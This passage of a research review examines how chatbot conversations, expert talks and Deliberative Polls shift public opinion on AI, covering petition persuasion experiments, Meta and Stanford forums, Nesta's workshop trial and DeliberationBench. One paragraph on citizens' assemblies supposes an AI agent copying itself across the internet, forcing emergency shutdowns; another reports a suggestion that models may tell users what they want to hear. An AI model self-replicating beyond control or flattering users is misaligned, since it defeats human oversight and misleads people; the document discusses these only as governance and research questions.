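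Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured attitudes and real behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI chatbot tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with a chatbot. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

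The researchers then checked whether the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. They found no significant relationship, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. People whose minds changed may still have been more likely to sign, because these figures compare versions of the conversation rather than individual people. The figures are also very imprecise. By the usual formula, the first is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with one from about −0.6 to 0.8.

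Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared strategies a chatbot could use to persuade people. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures. Other strategies, such as helping people plan when and how they would act, changed attitudes less but got more signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while behaviour changed mainly among people who did.

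An expert's talk usually resembles the factual strategy, so it may be better at winning over doubters than at getting supporters to act. But the factual conversations still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy. Every strategy did far better than a neutral conversation, and the choice between strategies mattered less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all. But signing takes little effort, and the participants were paid to have the conversation, so the same approach might not get people to attend meetings or change their votes.

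### How long do the effects last?

There is very little evidence on how long the effects of warnings about AI catastrophe last. Kestin and Soares measured opinions only on the evening of the event. Hoes and Gilardi excluded participants in one experiment from later ones, so the later experiments cannot serve as follow-ups. The Observatory did not measure duration either, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If half of its own effect lasted, the average estimate of extinction risk would fall from 20.3 to about 17 per cent, still above the original 13.5.

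National polls suggest that worry about AI can fade after a burst of warnings. In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race fell by 10 percentage points between 2023, the year of the extinction statement, and late 2024. The surveys questioned different people, and much else happened in between, so the drop cannot show how quickly the effect of a particular warning fades. But it is a reason not to assume that an answer given at the end of a talk reflects a lasting change of mind.

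## What happens to opinions when the public deliberates with experts?

In 2022, Norwegians who spent a day discussing AI and questioning experts became more willing to let the government use it in decisions about refugees, sick leave and parole. A year later, people in Brazil, Spain and the United States who spent a weekend discussing chatbots became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Deliberation can therefore move opinion toward AI or against it, depending on the proposal, though neither event was about catastrophic risk.

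### How a Deliberative Poll works

Both events were Deliberative Polls. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). He now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. He or his lab took part in every Deliberative Poll described below, so none of the results comes from a fully independent team.

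Organisers start by surveying a random sample of the population. They invite some of these people to deliberate and keep others as a control group. Participants receive a briefing, vetted by outside advisers, with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Discussions and expert sessions alternate for a day or a weekend, and then the participants and the control group answer the survey again.

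In Norway, each group chose two questions by majority vote, and a moderator put the most popular ones to the experts. This saves time, but a worry shared by only one or two people in each group is unlikely to reach the experts. If a tenth of participants wanted to ask about human extinction, they would have to persuade many others to vote for their question.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, used software instead of a human moderator for its 2023 forum. The software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was uncivil. The participants were not a random sample, because YouGov recruited them from its opt-in panels.

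### One proposal, worked through

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum about how chatbots should treat their users, in which 1,545 people deliberated in four countries, while 1,108 controls only answered the surveys. One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations to improve the service "even if the user is not informed". On a scale with a midpoint of 5, American participants' average rating of this proposal fell from 5.11 to 4.15.

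It is tempting to credit the whole fall to deliberation, but the average among American controls fell too, from 5.14 to 4.77. Perhaps the first survey had set them thinking about privacy, or they had seen something in the news. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the controls' change from the participants' change:

effect = (4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

Chang and colleagues report a statistically significant difference of −0.595 between American participants and controls, calculated from unrounded figures. More than a third of the fall in participants' scores would probably have happened without the event. In Germany the share was about half, since scores fell by 0.91 among participants and 0.45 among controls. The difference of −0.46 is not statistically significant. The American and German estimates differ by much less than their margins of error, so they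 don't show that deliberation changed American minds but not German ones.

The method assumes that without the event the participants would have changed as much as the controls did. This is doubtful when the groups start far apart. The largest effect in Germany, +1.01, was on a proposal that chatbots should rely mainly on organisations in the user's own country. The participants' average rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while the controls' average fell from 6.02 to 5.49, so more than half of the estimated effect came from the fall among the controls, who had not deliberated. If the gap at the start was partly chance, it would have tended to close anyway. That could explain why the gap closed, but not why the participants ended up 0.31 points above the controls.

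Chang and colleagues compare changes on 36 items in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty are statistically significant, while about seven would be expected to be significant by chance if deliberation had no effect. Most of the thirty are probably real, though any one of borderline significance may not be. On most items, participants' opinions did not move measurably more than the controls'. Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions matter too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

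### Hidden use or a delete button

The forum included three versions of the proposal about past conversations. They differ in whether the chatbot's maker informs users and whether users can see and delete their history. The table gives the difference-in-differences for each.

| Chatbots should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even if the user is not informed | −1.15 | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
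| if the user is informed | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.57 | +0.33 | +0.99 | +0.51 |

In the first and last rows, every figure except Germany's is statistically significant. Deliberation reduced support for using the data secretly and raised support for using it when people had control. Before the event, American participants preferred the version with a delete option (6.98 against 5.11), so deliberation strengthened an existing preference.

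Percentages of all participants give a slightly misleading picture of these shifts because deliberation also reduced the number of people without an opinion. The share of American participants who favoured the version with a delete option rose by about 11 points, from 67 to 78 per cent, but the share answering "don't know" fell from 10.6 to 2.5 per cent. Among those with an opinion, support rose by only 5 points, from 75 to 80 per cent. Support for the version that keeps users uninformed fell by 10 points among all participants and by 13 points among those with an opinion.

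One exception is the question of whether people should be able to use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person, where the effect was −0.73 in Brazil and +0.45 in Germany. The effect in Germany was positive because the control group became more opposed, while the participants hardly changed their ratings.

Participants also became more positive about AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose by 4 to 5 points in Brazil, Germany and the United States and by 9 points in Spain. These figures are weaker evidence than the ones above because Chang and colleagues' table of net effects covers only the proposals. Learning about a flaw did not necessarily lower people's opinion of the technology. In Spain, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 53 to 64 per cent, even as the overall view of AI improved.

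The share of Americans in the forum who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60 to 71 per cent between the two surveys, so some of the improvement in opinion may have come from using a chatbot at home.

### Norway's refugees, patients and prisoners

Deliberation raised support for AI more consistently in Norway. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) tested opinion on three government uses of AI: deciding where refugees should settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release on parole.

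The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives results for 118 participants and 89 controls. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means neither support nor opposition, participants' average support for AI rose from 4.28 to 5.22 on refugee placement, from 4.32 to 5.17 on sick leave and from 3.58 to 4.49 on parole. On parole, they went from leaning against AI to leaning slightly in favour. The controls' averages hardly changed, and subtracting those changes leaves increases of between about 0.85 and 1.0 points for the participants.

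Arnesen and colleagues present this as experimental evidence for a link between knowledge and support. The experiment shows that the event as a whole raised support, but knowledge of AI may not have been the reason. Participants' self-rated knowledge of AI rose by only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and their average rating was still between "little" and "somewhat good." They also reported learning more about how officials currently place refugees and choose whom to invite to meetings. Someone who learns how haphazard a caseworker's decision can be may accept an algorithm as the better option.

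The wording also made it easy to agree. The questions were about whether the authorities should be open to using AI, not whether an algorithm should have the final say. A person could answer yes while expecting an official to check every decision.

### The later forums

Meta held another forum in October 2024, this time about AI agents. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab, describes about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey and about 1,000 controls. Participants considered 19 proposals and preferred agents that let users actively choose what the agent remembers, disclose the tasks they complete, and ask clarifying questions before producing anything. They were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own without making this clear.

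After the event, fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents help people become more creative. CDDRL does not say whether these changes are larger than the control group's, so they may overstate the effect of deliberation, as the raw American figures did in 2023.

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab moved from product design to law, with a deliberation on the Colorado AI Act. State legislators passed the act in 2024, and it would require developers to protect consumers from "reasonably foreseeable risks or algorithmic discrimination", according to Government Technology. It covers systems that make or inform decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing, but not generative AI. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 national participants and 273 controls, plus 52 participants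 and 67 controls from Colorado.

That summary describes the poll's design but not how opinions changed, so the poll isn't yet evidence of a shift in either direction. Even with those results, the Colorado sample is too small to show much. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the margin of error on a net shift would be about 0.55 points nationally and 1.1 in Colorado. A shift as large as the American one in Meta's 2023 forum would exceed the national margin but not Colorado's.

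A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about agents in another forum, which involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if the agent protected privacy or needed the user's approval before completing an action. The lab does not mention a control group or give percentages.

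| Deliberative Poll | Topic | Participants | Controls | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | AI in refugee placement, sick leave and parole | 118 | 89 | Support up by 0.85–1.0 of 7 points, net of controls |
| Meta, 2023 | Chatbots' treatment of users | 1,545 | 1,108 | Less support for hidden data use, more for use with consent and deletion |
| Meta, 2024 | AI agents | about 900 | about 1,000 | Preference for transparency and consent |
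| Colorado AI Act, October 2025 | Rules for AI decisions about people | 202 US, 52 Colorado | 273 US, 67 Colorado | Not in the lab's summary |
| Industry forum, November 2025 | AI agents | 503 | none mentioned | Openness to riskier uses with safeguards |

### When does support rise, and for what?

These polls suggest that deliberation raises support for AI when the use is specific, the benefit is easy to see and someone stays in control. It raises support for restrictions when a proposal removes that control, such as when a company withholds information from users. The same people can shift in both ways over a single weekend. The Norwegian results fit the claim that deliberation makes the public "pro-AI", but only half of Meta's do.

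The pattern rests on only two polls with published net effects, and the agenda may have produced part of it. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum judged how a chatbot should behave, and none of the 36 items was about whether companies should build more powerful systems. People who can choose only between a product with safeguards and one without will naturally support the one with them. A poll that also offered "don't build it" might produce a different pattern.

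### Recommendations from panels and assemblies

Citizens' assemblies and panels use many of the same elements, but they aim to produce recommendations that members can agree on. They usually don't measure how each person's opinion changes.

The People's Panel on AI met in the week of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Its members, who came from across England, discussed AI with experts, attended events alongside the summit and followed news from it. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). This is the closest any of these events came to the politics of catastrophic risk, but it does not show that deliberation persuaded anyone, because members may have wanted such a body before they arrived. The organisers' anonymous evaluation survey can show what people thought of the process, but not what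 they would have thought about AI without it.

In November 2025, EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, held a four-day citizens' assembly on AI with 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland. They wrote 20 proposals on the role of the state, education, work, the traceability of AI-made content, and responsible practices. The proposals included a federal AI office, labels for human creative work, and measures against cybercrime, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

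Of the 734 people who answered the organisers' survey before the assembly, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. About four in ten chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of their two policy priorities. Yet loss of control was not one of the assembly's five issues. Members touched on it in their closing message, "AI, good servant, bad master", where they called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously.

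The fear may have faded as members learned more, or it may have turned into a demand for human control over everyday decisions. Or the group may have left it out when they had to agree on five issues, since a worry that most people share can still be nobody's first choice. The EPFL AI Center surveyed people only beforehand, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

### Deliberating about catastrophe

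A search found no deliberation on catastrophic risk or superintelligence that used a control group. The closest match was Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, in which a small group discussed whether anyone could stop AI before it causes a global disaster. One speaker wanted preventive measures now, before superintelligence arrives. Another complained that even the most knowledgeable people who want to stop it cannot suggest a feasible way. The speakers were not a sample of the public, and nobody measured their opinions before and after the discussion.

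Existing polls are a poor guide to what such a deliberation would find. In Meta's forum, many people who otherwise rejected a use of AI were comfortable with it if it came with a notice and a delete button. Experts have no equivalent safeguard for AI that escapes human control, and they disagree about whether one is possible. Participants might support development on condition that companies first prove their systems safe, then disagree about whether that amounts to a ban.

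The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk became more worried about extinction, but they had come to hear one main speaker argue that they should be. A Deliberative Poll would also give opponents equal time, and participants could end up more or less worried.

### Who turns up

Few people spend a day or a weekend talking about AI, and those who do may differ from the wider public. The Norwegian researchers started with 24,001 randomly chosen people and recruited 207, fewer than one in a hundred. Sixty-one per cent of participants had higher education, compared with 36 per cent of the others, and 81 per cent had voted in the 2021 election, compared with 69 per cent of the others.

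To check whether their atypical sample affected the results, Arnesen and colleagues weighted it to match the population, and found essentially the same effects. But they weighted by age, gender and county, not by education or voting, where the sample was least typical. The check therefore doesn't rule out that graduates respond to expert briefings differently from other people.

About a third of the 16,344 people YouGov surveyed for Meta's forum were interested in taking part. The organisers drew the control group from these interested people, which is better than comparing volunteers with people who had declined. However, only 39 per cent of those they invited to deliberate took part, while 74 per cent of the controls completed the second survey. Attending for a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a form, so the two groups were no longer quite alike.

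The problem was clearest in Germany, where participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 items before the event. Participants were more opposed to romantic relationships with chatbots, for instance, and more favourable to scientific sources. Chang and colleagues reply that the groups were similar overall, and that the controls give a baseline for judging change. Subtracting each group's starting point removes a fixed difference between them, but it doesn't help if people keen enough to attend are also more open to persuasion.

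The Swiss organisers addressed the problem by choosing among volunteers. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 replied and 177 were willing to attend. University graduates made up 44 per cent of those who replied and 49 per cent of those willing to attend. The organisers adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection, which brought the graduates' share down to 37.5 per cent of the final 40 members. That makes the assembly look more like the region, but volunteers without a degree may still be unusually interested in politics, and the members did vote regularly in Switzerland's referendums.

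### Who writes the briefing, and who pays

Briefings can influence people through the arguments they include and the options they leave out. For Meta's 2023 forum, an advisory committee checked the briefing and supplied many of the experts who answered questions. For the industry forum in November 2025, some of the bodies that vetted the materials also provided speakers. This overlap is convenient because people who know enough to check a briefing can also answer questions, but a mistake or omission that the advisers share could go unchallenged all weekend.

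Fishkin responds to worries about bias by saying that participants hear both sides. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, he describes them weighing the pros and cons of each proposal and questioning "panels of competing experts". He calls the results the public's "considered judgments". Competing experts do protect against one-sided arguments, but they protect less against a narrow agenda, because experts who disagree about how much a chatbot should remember may never discuss whether it should exist.

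Companies have an obvious interest in that agenda. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and has since worked with Stanford on forums where 550 people in the United States and India discussed wearable AI devices (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*).

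The 2023 results don't appear to have been shaped to suit Meta, their sponsor. Participants became more hostile to companies using their conversations without telling them, which doesn't help a company that makes money from personal data. Sponsorship could still matter in less visible ways. The finding that participants left more positive about AI is good publicity, and it is one of the findings without published control figures.

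Organisers and sponsors argue that companies are making these decisions anyway and should hear from the public first. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, said of the 2025 forum that technology serves people better when developers base it on people's feedback. That is a good reason for a company to hold a forum, but a weaker reason for the public to treat one as democratic control, since the company can adopt the recommendations it likes and ignore the rest.

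### What should an assembly decide?

Advocates of assemblies disagree about how much power to give them. Jeni Tennison and Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which organised the People's Panel, want decisions about AI in workplaces and communities to include everyone, "not just the privileged few" (*Let’s give people power over AI*). There have also been calls for a citizens' assembly in Scotland, such as Data-Driven Innovation's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Neither proposal requires lay people to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

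Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that an assembly should decide what society values and how much risk it will accept in return. It should also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and afterwards review whether they acted legitimately. It should not diagnose a technical incident, because this takes speed and specialist knowledge, and sharing the details with an assembly could be dangerous.

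The emergency limits are the most useful part of this proposal for catastrophic risk. If an AI agent started copying itself across the internet, officials might have only hours to decide whether to shut down data centres that hospitals and banks also use. No assembly could meet in time, but one could have decided a year earlier how much disruption officials may cause, for how long, and who must approve an extension.

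*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a Brussels citizen jury in which residents discussed an AI system that would distribute electricity during brownouts. Engineers can calculate how much electricity is available, but they have no special authority on whether a shop or an elderly person's flat should lose power first.

Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) proposes giving citizens a larger role through a global assembly chosen by lot. Members would serve for at most two or three years, work several hours a week, and have enough time to deliberate fully on any case. Longer service would help members learn the subject, but it would also make them less like the public they represent and more dependent on the experts who brief them every week.

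Separating values from technical facts is harder for catastrophe than for brownouts. An assembly might decide that no company may run more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If one expert puts the chance at one in a billion and another at one in ten, the assembly's limit can't be applied until somebody chooses between them. But the assembly could decide what should happen when experts disagree, for example that a company must convince sceptical reviewers before it proceeds. This is a judgement about who should bear the risk of a mistake, and citizens can make it without working out which expert is right.

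In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore objects that both warnings of catastrophe and calls to win the AI race leave decisions to a small elite. She thinks the public should start by deciding the broader question of what AI is for and what it should never do. Because time may be short, she would begin with a worldwide consultation through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, follow it with online discussions among citizens, and finish with national assemblies and a global one.

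The opening stage would reach far more people than any assembly, but they would answer a chatbot without debating one another or questioning rival experts, so it would lack most of what makes a Deliberative Poll informative. Landemore concedes that the users might not represent humanity, that AI models tend to compress moral differences when they summarise opinions, and that a few companies would control the models. She proposes the later stages partly as a remedy, with governments and the United Nations providing authority and money that the companies cannot. Her plan depends on those stages, because without them the companies whose power the public was supposed to check would have run the whole consultation.

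## Which part of a dialogue does the work?

Putting questions to an expert live may matter less than the organisers of public dialogues assume. In 2026 the British innovation foundation Nesta left this out of half its workshops on AI, and participants' attitudes shifted as much in those workshops as in the others. Two older experiments, on local taxes and natural gas, suggest that information can have almost no effect on opinions until people meet to discuss it. Neither experiment separated the effect of the discussion from that of the experts who took part in it.

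### Three parts in one package

A dialogue gives people information, contact with experts, and discussion with other citizens. If support for a safety law rises by 0.6 points over a weekend that includes all three, surveys before and after can't show how much each contributed. Neither can a comparison with a control group that stays at home, because the controls miss all three.

To separate the parts, researchers have to give different parts to randomly chosen people. In a factorial design everyone gets the same briefing, and chance decides who also questions experts, who also joins a discussion, and who does both. Suppose support then rises by these amounts:

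| | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Experts | +0.2 | +0.6 |

Experts add 0.1 points for people who don't discuss the issue and 0.3 for people who do, perhaps because discussion helps them think of better questions. A cheaper experiment that only removed the experts from a group discussion would find the 0.3-point effect, but wouldn't show that the effect is smaller without discussion. A search found no experiment on AI that tests all four combinations (with and without experts, with and without discussion), though several have removed or replaced one part.

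### Half the workshops without an expert

Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* describes 36 workshops on AI in public services. Nesta randomly assigned 280 people, broadly reflective of the UK, to workshops with or without a live Q&A with an independent AI expert. The materials, facilitators and platform were the same throughout. Everyone got the evidence from nine short animated videos, which Nesta had built with experts and had independently checked for balance and accuracy.

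Participants' attitudes moved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale whether or not they had questioned the expert. This figure combines responses to five statements about topics including trust, knowledge and comfort with public-sector AI. Both groups rated the quality of deliberation at 4.76 out of 5, and their views on how effective the process was were nearly the same. Those who had questioned the expert enjoyed the session more by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

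These results don't prove that the two formats are equally effective. Nesta acknowledges that the trial may have been too small to detect a difference, and publishes no margin of error for the attitude result. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 points and were slightly correlated within each workshop (0.05), the margin on the difference between formats would be roughly 0.19 points. The live expert could then have raised or lowered the 0.39 by almost half without the trial detecting it. To show that the formats are equal for practical purposes, researchers would have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out larger ones. On the same assumptions, a margin of 0.1 points would require about 1,000 people in 130 workshops.

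The rating scales also left little room for improvement. A workshop that already scores 4.76 out of 5 for quality can gain at most 0.24 points. It is less clear whether attitude scores had the same problem, because a change of 0.39 doesn't show how close to the top people ended up. In a combined score, two effects could also cancel out if the expert made people more comfortable with AI but less trusting of the officials using it.

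The videos matter most for interpreting the result because they already answered many of the questions that Nesta's research had found participants would want to ask. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding a live session to recorded expertise. A live expert might be much more useful to an organiser whose briefing materials are less thorough. The trial also had no group that skipped the workshops, so it can't show how much of the 0.39 change would have happened anyway.

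Nesta used one expert and one topic, and suggests that live questions might matter more where experts disagree. Experts disagree about catastrophic risk. Viewers can learn from a video that one scientist puts the chance of extinction near zero and another above 50%, but they may want to hear how each responds when the other calls their estimate baseless. A study on this subject would need several panels with different mixes of speakers, a group that saw only a short briefing, and separate measures of worry, trust and policy support. It would also need a test of what people had learned, which Nesta did not include.

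Experts may also be worth inviting because of what they learn. Nesta reports that they are often surprised by the quality of public thinking on their subject. It suggests that they may feel more responsible for acting on that thinking after taking part, and would like to test this next.

### Briefings before and after people meet

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated the effect of a Deliberative Poll's formal sessions from that of everything around them by varying the order of the agenda. In March 2002, 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend discussing how much service the local airport should offer and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. They had all received briefing materials on both issues. Eight randomly chosen small groups started with the airport, and the other eight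 with taxes. Everyone filled in the questionnaire again after the first session, when each half had discussed only one of the issues.

Most of the change in opinion on taxes came from the discussion session. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who had just discussed revenue-sharing moved 0.31 points away from local control and toward voluntary sharing, while those who had discussed the airport moved 0.01 points the other way. (One sentence in the manuscript swaps the two groups' figures, but the surrounding text makes the correct order clear.) After the groups switched topics, the group that had started with the airport moved 0.32 points by the end of the weekend.

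People who had discussed the airport moved 0.17 points against expansion, and the others moved 0.09 points the same way. Farrar and colleagues think most of this change came from reading and conversation before the weekend. They suggest that deliberation has less effect on issues people have already thought about, since the local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and mentioned revenue-sharing only seven times. The evidence for this contrast between the two issues is weaker than it looks, because the published significance level implies a margin of error of about 0.19 points on the 0.08-point difference between the airport groups. The session could therefore have had an effect of up to about 0.27 points.

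If their explanation also holds for AI, a dialogue might change opinions about unfamiliar measures, such as licensing new models, more than it changes general worry. In the Harvard audience, people who had heard least about extinction from AI changed their estimates most, which fits this pattern.

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of information without a meeting in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*. After Tanzania discovered large reserves of natural gas, they surveyed 2,001 adults about what the country should do with the money. They showed 702 of these adults, chosen at random, a video of about 30 minutes on the policy options. They also invited 401 of the viewers to Dar es Salaam for two days of small-group discussion and questions to experts, and 370 came. Interviewers telephoned people weeks later, so the results depend less on the mood of the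 event.

The video alone raised scores on a quiz about the gas discovery by 0.13 standard deviations but had no significant effect on any of five measures of policy opinion. The video and the event together raised support for selling gas abroad by nearly 0.3 standard deviations and for spending on social services by about 0.3, and cut support for handing the revenue out as cash by about 0.3. Support for transparency rose by 0.14. Most people had wanted to spend the revenue rather than save it, and deliberation did not change that.

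Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation "per se", and not information, changed these opinions. That is fair as far as the information in their video goes, but the deliberation event lasted two days and included experts. Quiz scores rose by over 0.3 standard deviations among people invited to the event, more than twice the gain from the video alone, so they may also have learned more there. A fairer comparison would give another group two days of lectures and expert answers without small-group discussion. The New Haven sessions also combined small groups with expert panels, and Farrar and colleagues leave open how much each contributed.

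Together, the Tanzanian and Nesta results might suggest, but do not establish, that talking to other citizens is what changes people's opinions. In Tanzania, a video did not change policy opinions, and in Britain, live experts added no measurable effect. But the two studies covered different subjects, countries and kinds of opinion, and Nesta ran no workshops without discussion for comparison.

### Software in the moderator's chair

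Human moderators are another part of these dialogues, and the need for them limits how many people can take part. The Stanford platform used for Meta's 2023 forum has no human moderators. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the platform gives each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time and that the group votes on when to move to the next item.

In 2021 organisers used the platform for America in One Room: Climate and Energy, a national Deliberative Poll with 661 controls and 962 participants in 104 small groups. Participants' answers changed significantly more than the controls' on 22 of the 27 questions that divided the parties most sharply. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more.

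So deliberation can change opinions without a human moderator. But the controls did not deliberate, so we can't tell whether human moderators would have produced larger or smaller changes. To find out, organisers would have to randomly assign groups to software or human moderators, with the same briefing and experts. Using software would also make large experiments cheaper, including the 130 workshops needed for a more precise version of Nesta's trial.

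### A chatbot instead of the group

A more drastic experiment used conversations with a language model in place of a weekend with other citizens and human experts. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. A randomly chosen quarter talked about travel, and the rest discussed policy proposals for ten minutes on average. The 65 proposals came from four earlier Deliberative Polls, on taxes and benefits, voting, climate, and how chatbots should behave.

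For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after these conversations with the average change in the original poll. Opinions tended to move the same way in both, and the association was statistically significant for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and for the others (p = 0.02). About 44 per cent of people who discussed a policy said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

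Hewitt and colleagues found no such association among people who had talked about travel, and take this as evidence that the policy discussion was responsible. They are probably right, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The travel group had a third as many people, so its averages are about 1.7 times as noisy and a real association would be harder to detect. A direct test of whether the two associations differ would be more convincing.

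The results suggest that some of the average movement in a Deliberative Poll comes from arguments people could also hear in private. They are consistent with the Tanzanian finding that information alone has little effect, because a chatbot also answers questions and responds to objections, which makes ten minutes with one closer to a private session with an expert than to a video. The measurements also came right after the chat, whereas the Tanzanian interviewers waited weeks.

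In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it was essentially unchanged (+0.03) after the private chatbot conversations. Opinions became slightly more spread out after those conversations, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that users may hear what they want to hear more often from models than from political opponents, but they did not test this.

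| Experiment | What one group had and the other lacked | Difference it made |
|---|---|---|
| Farrar and colleagues | A session on the issue, with small groups and experts | Large on taxes, unclear on the airport |
| Sandefur and colleagues | Two days of discussion and experts, after a video | Changed several policy opinions |
| Nesta | Live questions to an expert | None detected |
| Hewitt and colleagues | A policy conversation with a chatbot | Average changes like those in earlier polls |

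None of the 65 proposals concerned catastrophic risk. A chatbot discussing that subject would also be the product of a company with an interest in the answer. Hewitt and colleagues say any departure from the deliberative results would be especially worrying if it benefited the model's maker, but no Deliberative Poll on catastrophic risk exists for comparison.

### The same average, different people

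Even a perfect match between two sets of averages would not show that the same kinds of people had changed their minds. Suppose four people rate a proposal to pause AI development from 0 to 10, and their discussion could end in two ways:

| | Before | After, first version | After, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Cara | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Dev | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The average is 5 throughout, and both versions end with the ratings 3, 4, 6 and 7. In the first, Ana and Dev drift toward the middle and everyone keeps their place in the order. In the second, opponents and supporters change sides. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling opinion mixing and measure it with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of people:

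tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The first version has a tau of 1. In the second, two of the six pairs keep their order and four reverse it, so tau is −0.33.

Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to Meta's 2023 forum and to an earlier one in 2022, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. Tau was lower among participants than among controls on 93 per cent of questions in 2023 and 97 per cent in 2022, so deliberation reordered opinions more than answering the survey twice did. But the difference was small. In 2023 the typical tau was 0.33 for participants and 0.39 for controls, so about 66 per cent of pairs kept their order among participants and 69 per cent among controls. Most of the reordering also occurred among controls, who did not deliberate, partly because people give somewhat different answers each time they take a survey.

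Tau shows that people's relative positions changed, but researchers have to follow groups with different starting views to see who moved toward whom. In the climate poll, the parties moved closer largely because Republicans moved toward the Democrats' position, although Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear plants. Similarly, the average could stay the same after a dialogue on extinction even if sceptics became frightened and frightened people became calmer.

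Goyal and colleagues analyzed a 2021 deliberation with 617 participants linked to American colleges and universities. Language models rated 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, gave examples or anecdotes, and introduced new ideas. When a group's average statement was one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, the group's opinion rose by 1.6 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. People who had said nothing on the topic also moved, by 1.2 points. Their own change of mind cannot explain what the group said, because they made none of the statements. However, the event had no control group, and people may have been reacting to the same briefing.

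The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples, but the researchers found no similar increase when speakers raised new ideas. They advise organisers to encourage people to give reasons rather than simply provide more information. This would help explain why a live expert added so little to Nesta's workshops, where participants were already well briefed. However, both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between them could be due to chance, and a language model's rating of "novelty" may miss a single new fact that changed somebody's mind.

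## Does dialogue raise trust, and in whom?

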